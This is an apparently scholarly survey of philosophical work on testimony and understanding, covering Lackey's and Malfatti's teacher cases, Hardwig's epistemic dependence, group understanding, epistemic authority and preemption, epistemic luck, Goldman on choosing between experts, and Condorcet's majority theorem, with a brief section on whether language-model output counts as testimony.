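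If Lackey is right, the necessity principle is false. The sufficiency principle has counterexamples too. Fred Dretske imagines George, who can tell by taste that a Medoc is a Bordeaux but wrongly thinks that Chianti is a Bordeaux too. After drinking a Medoc at a party, George tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. He knows that he did, but Dretske thinks the friend can't learn it from him, because George would have told her the same thing after a glass of Chianti. Graham and Bachman suggest that the two kinds of counterexample are connected. If a hearer needs something more than a speaker who knows, that extra thing may be enough without the speaker's knowledge. Lackey thinks hearers need the speaker's statements to be reliable. Stella's are, because she sticks to the evidence when she teaches.

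Defenders of the necessity principle can adopt a weaker version, which requires only that someone in the chain of speakers has the knowledge. Paul Faulkner replies that Stella's case fits this version, since she only passes on what biologists know. Peter Graham answers with a creationist teacher who finds a fossil on a school trip and correctly tells his pupils that the creature lived there millions of years ago. Nobody knew this before, and the teacher doesn't believe it, so the pupils seem to be the first to know. Tyler Burge thinks the knowledge was already spread along the chain, since other people knew what such fossils show.

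Carter and Nickel describe a chain of people who pass on a result that none of them believes. Three leading physicists share a religious belief that rules out the existence of a certain particle. One of them observes the particle, the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result to an advanced class. Carter and Nickel conclude that the pupils gain knowledge that nobody before them had. Burge would say that the chain as a whole had this knowledge. Carter and Nickel worry that this reply is dogmatic, because people also gain knowledge from instruments that give their readings in words, and nobody has to suppose that the instruments know anything.

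Joachim Horvath suggests a more modest requirement, that the first person in the chain must have access to some source of knowledge other than testimony. The physicists meet it because they ran the experiment. Horvath thinks that even this requirement has a counterexample, but it fits the cases of the teachers and the physicists. In each of these cases, someone has good evidence and bases what they tell others on it, whatever they privately believe.

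### Lilith and climate change

In Malfatti's example, a high school principal asks a teacher, Lilith, to give a seminar on climate change. She reads the right sources, including the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. She then teaches her students that human activity is raising the earth's temperature and explains in detail how greenhouse gases cause the warming. Outside the classroom she denies this, believing that the warming is natural and unavoidable and that a cooler period will follow. She teaches the scientific account because she thinks a teacher has a duty to share what most scientists think.

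To decide what Lilith understands, Malfatti separates understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon by means of it. A historian of science can understand phlogiston theory, which explains burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. She does not thereby understand burning, because there is no phlogiston. Understanding a theory doesn't require believing it either. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen wrote a book on quantum mechanics but withholds belief from what theories claim about unobservable things, and Malfatti thinks it would be absurd to deny that he understands quantum theory. In her view, a person who understands a theory meets six conditions:

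1. She knows which claims belong to the theory.
2. She knows how the claims are related and which of them depend on others.
3. She can reason within the theory and draw the right inferences from it.
4. She can apply it to what people observe, for example to make predictions.
5. She knows what the world would be like if the theory were true.
6. She knows which mechanisms, according to the theory, bring about what people observe.

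Lilith meets all six. She can work out that, according to the theory, temperatures would probably not be rising this fast without humans. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a shrinking glacier and predict that it will be gone in about a century unless emissions fall. When asked why sea levels are rising, she can give the theory's answer. So she understands the theory of human-caused climate change, though Malfatti denies that she understands climate change itself.

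Lilith never prefaces her statements with "according to the theory", so her students assume that she believes what she tells them, and they come to believe it too. When something puzzles them, they ask questions, and she shows them how it fits with the rest. Malfatti concludes that Lilith transmits her understanding of the theory to her students and generates in them an understanding of climate change that she lacks.

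### Whether Lilith lacks understanding or only belief

Many philosophers would say that Lilith fails to understand climate change simply because her beliefs about its causes are false. Malfatti doesn't want to rely on this, because Elgin and others argue that false representations can give people understanding. The ideal gas model, for example, describes molecules that have no size and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet the model helps people see how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

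Malfatti therefore gives two other reasons. One is that Lilith has two rival explanations of the warming in mind and prefers the weaker one, though she cannot show what is wrong with the stronger. The other is that Lilith disagrees with nearly all the experts, who have considered far more evidence than she has. An anonymous referee objected that Galileo also disagreed with the experts. Malfatti replies that Galileo was himself an expert, and that an expert who disagrees with equals may reasonably stand by his view.

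These reasons show that Lilith's belief is unreasonable, but it is less clear that they show a lack of understanding. Suppose that she wakes up convinced that the scientists are right, without having learned anything new. On Malfatti's account she now understands climate change, although her ability to explain and predict it in class has not changed. The only difference is in the opinions she gives as her own. She would now tell a friend the right reason why the glaciers are shrinking, instead of saying that the causes are natural. Hills counts giving the right reason as one of the abilities that make up understanding, so it is fair to say that Lilith lacked something, though an examiner who asked only what the theory implies would not have noticed.

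The students have only one thing that Lilith lacks, belief in the theory, and even pessimists agree that people can gain belief by being told. Lilith already grasped how the parts of the theory fit together. Her case therefore counts against the claim that a speaker must understand a phenomenon to help others understand it, but it doesn't show that someone who grasps nothing could teach others to grasp anything. Malfatti's conclusion applies only to speakers who understand the theory they are teaching.

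### Whether the students really understand

The students rely on a false assumption about what their teacher believes, but this may not prevent them from gaining knowledge, since people can sometimes come to know something by way of a false belief. For example, a lecturer who counts 53 people in a room of 52 can still know that her hundred handouts are enough. Graham and Bachman attribute the opposing view, that such an assumption prevents a hearer from gaining knowledge, to Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner.

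The assumption makes part of what the students have gained fragile. If one of them met Lilith at a party and heard her real opinion, he might begin to doubt that human beings are warming the planet, since his belief depends on his trust in her. He would still be able to explain how they could be, because his grasp of the theory, once he has it, does not depend on that trust.

Another objection is that Lilith only passes on understanding that comes from climate scientists. Malfatti replies with a variation on the case. Lilith's sister Yael, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that rats are multiplying there and ruining crops, and that no scientist has looked into why. Lilith reasons that, if the theory is true, pollution is making the region warm quickly. The heat and the resulting water shortage could have killed off the cats that normally eat the rats. Malfatti stipulates that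 this explanation is correct. Lilith shares it with her students, who seem to be the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

The variation is less convincing than the original, because Lilith accepts that the earth is getting warmer and denies only that people are responsible. She can therefore believe that heat killed the cats and that the rats multiplied as a result, which is most of the explanation. If understanding comes in degrees, Lilith was the first to understand fairly well why the rats multiplied, and her students traced the causes one step further back. A teacher who denied the warming itself would make a better example. Burge could also reply, as he does about the fossil, that the materials for the understanding were already spread among the climate scientists, Yael and Lilith.

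### Messengers, copyists and books

The harder case is a speaker who doesn't understand even the theory. Carter and Nickel describe Rupert, who has lost his voice and whose internet connection has failed. He writes down questions for his eight-year-old son Ian to ask the internet company over the phone. Ian repeats the answers without understanding them, and Rupert uses them to fix the connection. Defenders of the necessity principle can say that this is hearsay, not testimony, because Ian acts like an answering machine. That may protect the principle, but Rupert has still learned what to do.

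If the technician had also explained why the connection failed, and Ian had repeated the explanation word for word, Rupert, who knows something about routers, could have understood the fault. In the same way, readers can come to understand eclipses from a printed book, or from a treatise that its copyist didn't understand. In a footnote, Malfatti accepts that a hearer who already partly understands a subject can learn more about it from a speaker who doesn't understand it. She sets such hearers aside and concentrates on beginners. But every hearer needs some background to follow an explanation, so her exception may cover most ordinary learning.

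Rupert needs Ian's words to be accurate, and not by accident. Graham requires only that a message safely carry the information. On his view, even wind in the trees that happened to sound like speech could give someone knowledge, as long as it would not make those sounds unless the message were true. For understanding, the words also have to supply steps between cause and effect that the hearer can follow, and usually someone who understood the subject chose those steps. That person need not be the speaker, and Burge notes that there are proofs and scientific explanations that no single person fully commands.

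A carrier's own understanding still matters. If Ian left out a "not", he would have no way of noticing, while Lilith would probably see that the sentence contradicted the rest of the theory. Lilith can also work out which false belief is keeping a student from following her and try another explanation. A book gives every reader the same explanation, so it works best for those whose difficulties the author foresaw.

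### Text written by language models

A language model can answer follow-up questions, as Lilith can, and it may never have had beliefs about the subject. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as reliable ways to transmit information that people have already reasoned through. On this view, a model cannot justify what it passes on because it cannot evaluate how it learned. In this respect it resembles Ian, or Stella without her evidence. Unlike Ian, a model composes new sentences, and some of them are false claims that no person ever made. A reader therefore cannot assume that someone earlier in the chain has checked a particular explanation.

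*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that readers can understand a sentence by the conventions of English without its producer understanding it that way. The paper imagines a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and a model trained on that community's texts. It allows that readers can give a model's output a kind of substitute meaning. According to *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Luciano Floridi similarly holds that such output has no meaning until a human reader supplies one.

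Even if this is correct, it doesn't settle what readers can learn. The copyist's reader can understand eclipses even if the marks mean nothing to the copyist. But it does raise doubts about whether the model is testifying. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of a speaker, because it takes no responsibility for what it produces. Measurement, review and correction can begin again when a person or institution takes up the text, for example as a news story or a scientific paper.

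Whether the model understands may still matter as evidence. People usually take a fluent explanation as a sign that the speaker grasps the causes, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that this sign may mislead them when the speaker is a model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case. To decide how far to trust the answer, the doctor has to distinguish degrees of competence that a description of the model as a function from text to probabilities does not capture. Malfatti's conditions for understanding a theory are useful here because none of them mentions belief, so a doctor or researcher can test whether a model draws the right inferences and predictions from a theory without first deciding whether it believes anything. Her conditions do include being aware of how claims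 are related, however, and some philosophers would deny that a model is aware of anything.

### Who deserves the credit

If a student can gain understanding from a teacher who lacks it, a further question is who deserves credit for that understanding. On Pritchard's view, as Malfatti reports it, the credit goes mainly to the person who understands, just as credit for a winning tennis shot goes mainly to the player, even though she may owe a great deal to her coach. In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti instead compares gaining understanding to scoring a football goal after a brilliant pass. She argues that a person can depend on others for understanding in the same three ways as for knowledge.

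In the weakest form of dependence, another person only puts someone in a position to find out for herself. For example, a stranger at an airport mentions a gate change, and the traveller checks the screen. Werner Heisenberg is said to have hit on an idea about electrons after watching a man pass in and out of the light of streetlamps, and Heisenberg deserves all the credit for that idea.

In an example of closer dependence, Sherlock Holmes infers from a dead woman's damp coat that she had come from Cardiff, and he explains every step to Watson. Watson now has the reasons himself, but he would never have found them without Holmes. In the third kind of dependence, one person's knowledge or understanding continues to depend on another's. A theatregoer whose view is blocked by a pillar knows that Othello has killed Desdemona only because the person next to her saw it and told her. In Malfatti's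 example for understanding, Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan killed a woman in a locked apartment. Watson follows the theory and sees how it explains the evidence, but he takes Holmes's word that no other explanation is better. Malfatti thinks that Watson understands the death and that most of the credit belongs to Holmes.

She grants that Watson had to understand the theory himself, and Pritchard could build on that. Holmes deserves the credit for finding the explanation, but this does not mean he deserves the credit for Watson's grasp of it. Watson deserves little credit for understanding the theory because it is easy to follow once stated. A student who spends weeks making sense of a published proof deserves much of the credit for understanding it, though none for the proof itself. Credit is also an unreliable way to tell where understanding comes from, since a printed book can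 be the source without deserving any.

Malfatti expects critics to object that Watson cannot understand the death unless he can compare the possible explanations himself. She replies that being able to compare them would improve his understanding, but that he already has some. Suppose general relativity turns out to be the final theory of gravity. She thinks it would be very odd to say that physicists who have mastered it don't understand gravity at all because they cannot list the alternatives Einstein ruled out.

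Lilith's students are in much the same position as Watson. They can follow the theory of climate change, but they rely on other people's judgment that it is better than rival theories, a judgment Lilith doesn't share. Their trust is well placed only because she teaches them the scientists' conclusion instead of her own.

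## Relying on experts and understanding held by groups

Lilith's students rely on scientists they have never met, and those scientists rely on one another. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) illustrates this with a three-and-a-half-page physics paper that has 99 authors. The team fired a beam of high-energy light into a chamber of hydrogen to find out how often it produced charmed particles, which are subatomic particles that break up almost at once.

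William Bugg, one of the 99 authors, described the work to Hardwig. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had called for it. Even someone who lived long enough to do everything alone would have been overtaken, because Bugg expected another group to have a better technique within three years.

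### Knowing on trust and knowing together

Hardwig reduces this kind of cooperation to a chain of five people:

- A has found out that *m*.
- B has found out that *n*.
- C relies on A for *m* and knows that *o* follows from it.
- D relies on B for *n* and on C for *o*, and knows that *p* follows from the two together.
- E relies on D for *p*.

If there is no other way to find out that *p*, and nobody in the chain knows it, then much of modern science is not knowledge, which Hardwig finds hard to believe. He offers a choice between two other answers. One is that D and E know that *p* on trust, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that only the community of all five knows it, so D and E can say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand it, but gives up the idea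 that a knower is always a person. Hardwig thinks it may be the easier one to accept.

The choice looks different for understanding. E may know that *p* because she knows that D is reliable, but this does not help her see why *p* is so. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle when he has no idea what a quark is, and asks whether he would then know it. Even if he would, he clearly wouldn't understand it. D is better off than E because she knows the link between *n*, *o* and *p*. If she sees why that link holds, she understands to some degree why *p* is so, even though she takes *n* and *o* on trust. If a full understanding of *p* includes all the links and the evidence for *m* and *n*, nobody in the chain has it, and only the group could.

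### Letting an expert's word replace one's own reasons

Hardwig thinks that E is right to defer, because people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether they are any good. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think that an expert is biased or lying. Deferring is also harder when experts disagree, which a later section covers.

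Zagzebski makes a stronger claim. She borrows from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, who held that an authority's order replaces a person's other reasons for acting rather than adding to them. According to Zagzebski, if someone is an authority for me, the fact that this person believes something likewise replaces my own reasons for or against believing it. Philosophers call this preemption. I don't have to forget my reasons, but my belief no longer rests on them. Zagzebski thinks I should treat someone this way if I judge, on careful reflection, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself.

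The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a weather forecaster is right nine times out of ten, and a hiker who studies the clouds is right seven times out of ten. If the hiker always believes the forecast, he will be right nine times out of ten too. If he sometimes overrules it, he will do worse, unless he can tell when the forecaster is likely to be wrong.

Critics reply that people sometimes can tell, because they have evidence that the authority lacks. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells the philosopher Józef Bocheński's story about training as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully worked out that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński did as he was told. The instructor had apparently never considered his calculations,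 which may have been good.

Croce gives a simpler case in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*. A man who has lost his glasses hears a bird that he takes to be a red cardinal. His sister, who doesn't know the song, sees a brilliant red bird with a red mask and says that it is a cardinal. She is the authority, but his belief has better support if it rests on the song as well as on her word. Zagzebski replied to a similar case that an ornithologist would already have noticed anything the man could notice. That is plausible for an ornithologist, but not for the sister, since she doesn't know the song.

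Defenders of preemption try to exclude such cases. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann argue that if a layperson has a method as good as the authority's, the question is no longer within the authority's domain. For example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. But Jäger points out that, by the same rule, the astronomer would lose her authority even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. Arnon Keren argues instead that trusting someone means being less guarded, and that people who hold on to their own reasons remain guarded. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so people can give an expert's word special weight without letting it replace all their other reasons.

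In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Jennifer Lackey argues that people should never believe preemptively, although she also denies that they should always add an authority's reasons to their own. Elsewhere she argues that people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists will choose their authorities accordingly, and if they let those authorities replace their own reasons, they will have nothing left to correct them with. Jäger replies that this is only a problem if an authority is anyone whom a person takes to be one. If an authority has to be better placed to find the truth, supremacist leaders are not authorities. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong people to trust.

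Preemption therefore works best for people with no useful evidence of their own. Hardwig has none for relativity, since he can't even read the articles that support it. A person whose sources are partly mistaken and partly invented is in a worse position, because she also has to find out which are authorities, and her own reasons may be the only way to catch an impostor.

### Authorities who help people understand

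Jäger also objects that preemption ignores understanding. He holds that someone understands a subject better as she comes to see how much weight the reasons for and against a view deserve. An authority can help by showing her new reasons and rearranging the ones she already has. Jäger calls such a person a Socratic authority, because Plato's Socrates helped people in this way while often lacking the answers himself. Schoolteachers and professors usually want students to see where their reasoning went wrong and where it was right, rather than to drop their own reasons and adopt the teacher's conclusion.

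Zagzebski has a possible answer, because preemption is about what a belief is based on. Like Lilith's pupils, a student can believe a theory on someone else's word and still explain it and reason with it. Jäger is right, however, that an authority who offers only conclusions gives the student nothing to understand. Malfatti and Findl similarly argue, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, that a speaker can transmit understanding to someone who knows less, but only by acting as a Socratic authority.

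Great expertise is not enough to help others understand. Croce distinguishes experts, who know more than most people and can answer new questions in their field, from authorities, who are better placed than some particular person and respond to that person's needs. He imagines a leading physicist, Professor Ivory Tower, who has no students and shares her results with no one. She is an expert but not an authority for anyone. A student who took one course on Baltic literature can be an authority for a friend who knows nothing about it, though she could never add to the subject. Croce thinks an authority needs an ongoing relationship with the learner, since otherwise she can't know whether he wants a fact, an explanation or help finding out for himself. Malfatti and Jäger (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, add that authorities who foster understanding need a virtue they call epistemic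 empathy. Presumably a teacher with this virtue would find out how the subject looks to a student before trying to explain it.

If Croce is right, a reader of books and websites may rely on many experts, none of whom is an authority for that reader. That seems too strict as an account of whom to believe, since a good textbook deserves belief whether or not its author has met the reader. But an author can't respond to a reader's difficulties as Lilith can to a student's.

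### How a group could understand

Even the best teacher from the charm experiment could explain only part of it in detail. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd, who is optimistic about testimony, asks whether a group can understand something that no member does. People talk as if groups understood things, but Boyd admits that this proves little, since advertisers even say that sunglasses companies understand things. He thinks there is better evidence in groups' ability to explain things and solve problems that are too complex for one person.

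On a simple account, a group understands something if all or most of its members do. Boyd argues against this with an example of two historians, Celine and Tamika. Celine thinks barbarian invasions were the main cause of Rome's fall, and Tamika thinks it was corruption. Suppose both causes were real and either alone would have been enough to bring Rome down. Both women then understand the fall of Rome to some degree, but as a pair they can't give an explanation they both accept.

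Counting votes doesn't help either. Suppose a third historian accepts both causes. Two of the three accept the invasions as a cause and two accept the corruption, but only one believes that Rome fell because of both. The group would adopt the full explanation if it voted on each cause separately, but reject it if it voted on the explanation as a whole. Philip Pettit had described the same kind of paradox for group belief.

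So Boyd prefers the view that a group's understanding does not depend only on whether its members understand. He then has to explain how a group could grasp anything. He compares group grasping to four friends pulling a man out of a fast river with a rope that none of them could have held alone. On his account, a group grasps why something is so if it has a representation of the thing and the reasons for it, and if its members rely on one another to reach that understanding. Each must recognise that she is contributing and that she couldn't succeed alone. The reliance must be mutual. If one student does a whole group project while the others watch, she understands the topic but the group doesn't. In a large laboratory, members may rely directly only on their own team, as long as the teams rely on one another.

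Boyd's main example is a pair of garages with equally good specialists. A car makes an odd noise because of a combined problem with its brakes and wheel alignment. In one garage the mechanics trust one another and talk, so together they can find the cause, explain it to the owner and watch for it in other cars. In the other garage they distrust one another and work separately, so they may fix both faults without ever finding out what made the noise. They have all the separate pieces of knowledge that the first group has, but nobody connects them.

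Boyd attributes the group's understanding to mutual reliance, but his example combines trust with communication, and communication seems to matter more. The physicists in the charm collaboration met to argue about how to analyse the data and present the results. Colleagues who check one another's work may understand more as a group than colleagues who take it for granted.

### Testing a group and one of its members

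Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, judges groups by what they can do, as Hills judges people. He holds that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it. He then asks when the abilities belong to the group itself. He thinks it makes sense to say that a group understands only if describing it as one thinker, with beliefs, aims and ways of solving problems, helps to explain and predict what it does. If the strangers in a class, some of them experts, each wrote their own answers on one shared exam paper, some answers would be excellent, but nobody could predict the next one by treating the class as a single thinker.

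The charm team behaved somewhat like a single thinker, because it published one agreed account. To work out how often the beam produced charmed particles, the team looked for particles that broke up within a centimetre of a collision. It discarded the cases that other particles could have produced, and 37 of the 47 events passed every check. The table applies Hills's six abilities to the question of why the team got the rate it did. It gives a reasonable guess at how the whole team would do, compared with a member who worked only on the photographs.

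| Ability | The team | The member |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone's explanation | Can follow a point about any step by passing it to whoever did that step | Can follow points about tracks, but perhaps not about the beam |
| Explain in one's own words | Wrote the article and argued over it | Can explain why she rejected a track, but mostly repeats the rest |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Can calculate the figure from the events | Can do this if colleagues supply the other numbers |
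| Draw the conclusion in a similar case | Can work out how a blurrier camera would change the figure | Can tell that it would hide some tracks, but not how much the figure would change |
| Give the reason for the outcome | Can trace the figure to the events, the checks and the equipment | Can name the 37 events, then has to refer questions to others |
| Give the reason for a similar outcome | Can look for the cause of another laboratory's lower figure in its beam, cameras or checks | Would notice a cause in the photographs and could miss one elsewhere |

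The member doesn't fail completely on any row, because she understands her own part well and the rest in outline. Bugg understood enough of the experiment to describe all of it to a philosopher. The team's advantage is a matter of degree and is largest in similar cases, where the answer may depend on several specialties at once.

### Whether group understanding is only shorthand

Many people will find it odd to say that a team grasps anything, because grasping seems to happen in someone's mind. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that when people say a group solved a problem, they only mean that several people together brought about the solution. The group need not be a further agent, even if no member could have solved the problem alone. Robert Rupert argues on grounds of simplicity that there is no need to add a group mind if the thoughts of individuals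 and their physical surroundings explain everything a group does.

Boyd considers a related objection, that a group may produce understanding without having any. For example, someone who consults several scientists may end up understanding a complex fact, but the understanding is then hers. He replies that no mechanic in the good garage ends up understanding how to fix a whole car, so that understanding must belong to the garage. This assumes that there is a single understanding of the whole car, and a sceptic can say that there are only several partial ones. She can add that when the mechanics discuss the noise, at least one of them will probably come to see how the brakes and the alignment combined to cause it. If none of them did, it is hard to see how they could explain it to the owner.

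Delarivière argues that talk of what a group thinks is only sometimes shorthand for what its members think. If a class always gives the answer that most of its members agree on, then "the class thinks" is just a shorter way of describing most of the members. At the other extreme, he imagines a planet that takes an exam, with each inhabitant playing the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet would answer as well as the expert, but knowing what each inhabitant thought about the exam would not help anyone predict the answers. Delarivière concludes that the planet understands, even though no inhabitant has to understand anything. Ned Block found a similar idea absurd, but Delarivière replies that a conclusion can be surprising without being false.

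No existing team is like that planet. Delarivière compares intermediate cases to writing. The editor of an anthology is not the author of its stories, but someone who built a coherent novel from single sentences by other writers would deserve most of the credit for it. By this standard, the charm team is somewhere in between. Bugg could say who did which job, but after all the arguments about the final analysis, it would be hard to trace it to particular members.

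Delarivière only claims that describing the group as one thinker can explain things that describing its members can't easily explain. That will convince someone who thinks, with Hills, that understanding consists of abilities, but not someone who thinks that abilities only result from understanding, because she can trace the team's abilities to its members' partial understanding. Neither side has to say that every member understands the whole. But in real groups, someone has to see each connection. If D in Hardwig's chain did not know that *n* and *o* lead to *p*, the community would still know that *n* and that *o*, but nobody could infer *p* from them.

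### What a person who defers has and lacks

Hardwig says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer, though he doesn't have the evidence himself. Suppose a woman believes this because her doctor, whom she has good reason to trust, told her. Her belief is true, and on Hardwig's first answer she has knowledge. She can stop smoking, conclude that smoking raises her brother's risk, and warn him. But her reasons are about the doctor, and Hardwig points out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson discovers that an expert has evidence for it.

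Her lack of understanding shows when the question changes. If her brother asks whether smoke from a wood stove is dangerous too, she has to go back to the doctor. If he says that their grandfather smoked until he was ninety-five, she may know that doctors aren't impressed by such stories without being able to say why. Hardwig grants that a rational layperson may have to accept that her objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. Someone who understood the matter could see what was wrong with it.

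A doctor could give her some of the understanding she lacks by explaining that smoke damages the cells of the lungs, that the damage adds up over the years, and that chance determines which smokers fall ill. She would still take each statement on trust, but she could now answer her brother about their grandfather and make a sensible guess about the stove.

She might also say "we understand why smoking causes cancer", meaning people in general. Hardwig's community of knowers includes E, who only takes D's word, so the woman can also say "we know". Boyd's condition is harder for her to meet. She relies on the cancer researchers, but they don't rely on her to understand the disease, so she is like the students who watched someone else do the project. Counting herself among those who understand is an easy mistake to make. In psychology experiments, people rate their own understanding higher when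 they hear that others understand.

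## Luck, conflicting sources and agreement between sources

The woman who learns from her doctor that smoking causes cancer has good reason to trust the doctor. Other people find a good source by accident, or get a true answer from a bad one. Pritchard (2009) distinguishes two kinds of luck in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, and illustrates them elsewhere with another house fire. A man comes home to find his house in flames and asks someone in a fire officer's uniform what happened. The person correctly answers that a faulty breaker box started the fire.

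In one version, the person in uniform is on the way to a costume party and has guessed the answer. This is intervening luck, which comes between the man's belief and the truth. In the other, the man asks a real officer, but most of the people in uniform around him are party guests who would have given him a false answer. This is environmental luck, because his source is good and the risk of error comes from his surroundings.

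Both kinds have well-known counterparts in the debate about knowledge. A shepherd mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a sheep is hidden behind the dog. A driver looks at a real barn in a county where most of what look like barns are only painted fronts. Most philosophers deny that either has knowledge. Pritchard thinks that understanding is different. On his view, the man who asked the real officer understands why his house burned down, because he has the right beliefs and got them in the right way, but the man who asked the party guest does not.

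### Who grants understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig started this dispute in 2003 with a reader who can answer any question about the Comanche dominance of the southern plains of North America. Most history books on the subject are wrong, but the ones she consulted are right, though she had no reason to prefer them. Kvanvig holds that she understands the Comanche dominance without knowing about it. *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, quotes the passage. She is like the man who found the real officer. In Pritchard's variation, the book is a collection of rumours that is right by chance, which is more like asking the party guest.

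Kvanvig's reasoning seems to cover both readers, because he thinks understanding depends on how a person's beliefs fit together, not on where they came from. He even accepts that a creature assembled by a lightning strike, with a great many true beliefs, would understand things without knowing them. Kevin Morris also thinks people can come to understand something from a speaker who doesn't understand it, so he resists Pritchard's verdict on the party guest.

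Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, objects that the case of the real officer differs from the barn case. If the driver had stopped in front of a fake, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong, whereas if the man had asked a guest, he would have formed a different belief, perhaps that an arsonist started the fire. So the man was lucky only in the evidence he got, and that kind of luck often doesn't prevent knowledge. A bystander who sees a bank robber's mask slip knows that the robber is Jesse James, even if he would have seen nothing from a few steps away. Khalifa concludes that the man may well know why his house burned down. He is less sure that the man understands why, since the man would apparently have believed a false explanation just as readily.

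The comparison with the bystander is imperfect, because from a few steps away the bystander would have had no opinion, while the man would have had a false one. In a closer example from John Hawthorne, several children each get a different book, and each book gives a different capital for Austria. Hawthorne thinks the child whose book gives Vienna knows the capital. According to Wilkenfeld and colleagues, Grimm agrees and thinks there are similar cases of understanding, although he denies both knowledge and understanding in cases like the barn case.

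Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, accepts Khalifa's point about the officer, but he thinks better examples show that environmental luck does not make understanding any less complete. On his view, intervening luck allows some understanding but always leaves it incomplete.

People outside philosophy seem to care much less about luck than philosophers do. Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that luck had only a weak effect on whether people attributed knowledge or understanding to someone, and that people were no more willing to attribute understanding than knowledge. In *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) found that participants without philosophical training did not treat luck as a threat to either. Participants who reported such training thought, as Pritchard does, that luck was more compatible with understanding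 why than with knowledge, but those with a lot of training in epistemology held the opposite view.

As with the boy whose father blamed the wiring, what the man can do is a better guide to whether he understands than the words people use. Suppose the party guest had reached every step between the breaker box and the fire by lucky guesses. If the man followed the explanation, he could still deal with the barn and its chewed cables as well as someone who had heard it from an officer. But he had no good reason to believe the guest, and he would be foolish to ask the same person anything else.

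### How a novice can choose between experts

A person may get one right answer by luck, but is unlikely to get many in a row that way. If one in ten people in uniform is a real officer, and someone asks ten questions, each to a uniformed person picked at random, the chance of reaching an officer every time is one in ten billion. To learn a whole subject from sources of mixed reliability, people need some way to tell which sources are reliable.

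Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately come from testimony. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, the hearer reasons that people like this speaker have generally been right about things like this, so the speaker is probably right now. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have some reason for doubt. The two views differ less when a hearer knows that many of her sources are bad, since that is already a reason for doubt. But checking sources against one another can be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who relies on Carly to find out whether Bill is trustworthy, and may then need Bill's word about Carly.

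Alvin Goldman, who made the fake barns famous, looked for a way out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asks what a novice can go on when two apparent experts contradict each other. Suppose that one investigator blames the wiring for a fire and another blames an arsonist, and that the homeowner knows nothing about either. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

1. **The experts' arguments.** She may not be able to judge whether a burn mark points to arson, but she can notice that one investigator answers every objection and the other ignores them.
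2. **Agreement.** She can find out how many other experts take each side.
3. **Assessments by other experts.** These include qualifications and professional reputation.
4. **Interests and biases.** One investigator may work for an insurance company that doesn't have to pay for arson.
5. **Track records.** She can find out how often each investigator has been right before.

Some of this evidence is weak. A practised speaker can win a debate while being wrong, and a whole profession can share a bias. Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can judge some track records themselves, because some expert claims that they can't assess at first become easy to check later. For example, few people can check an astronomer's calculations for an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day.

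Goldman argues that another person's agreement with a claim adds evidence for it only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the hundredth follower's agreement adds nothing, because she would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. For her agreement to count, she must be able to catch some of the guru's mistakes, though she need not be completely independent of him.

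### When the majority is right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind this in 1785. Suppose that someone wants to know whether there was a thunderstorm on the night of the fire. She asks five neighbours, who answer independently and are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
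- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five are right with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078

These probabilities add up to 0.683, so the majority of five is more reliable than any one neighbour. With twenty-five neighbours, the majority's reliability rises to about 0.85. If all the neighbours copied their answer from one person, it stays at 0.6 however many there are. It is also 0.6 if just three of the five copied from one person, because those three decide the majority.

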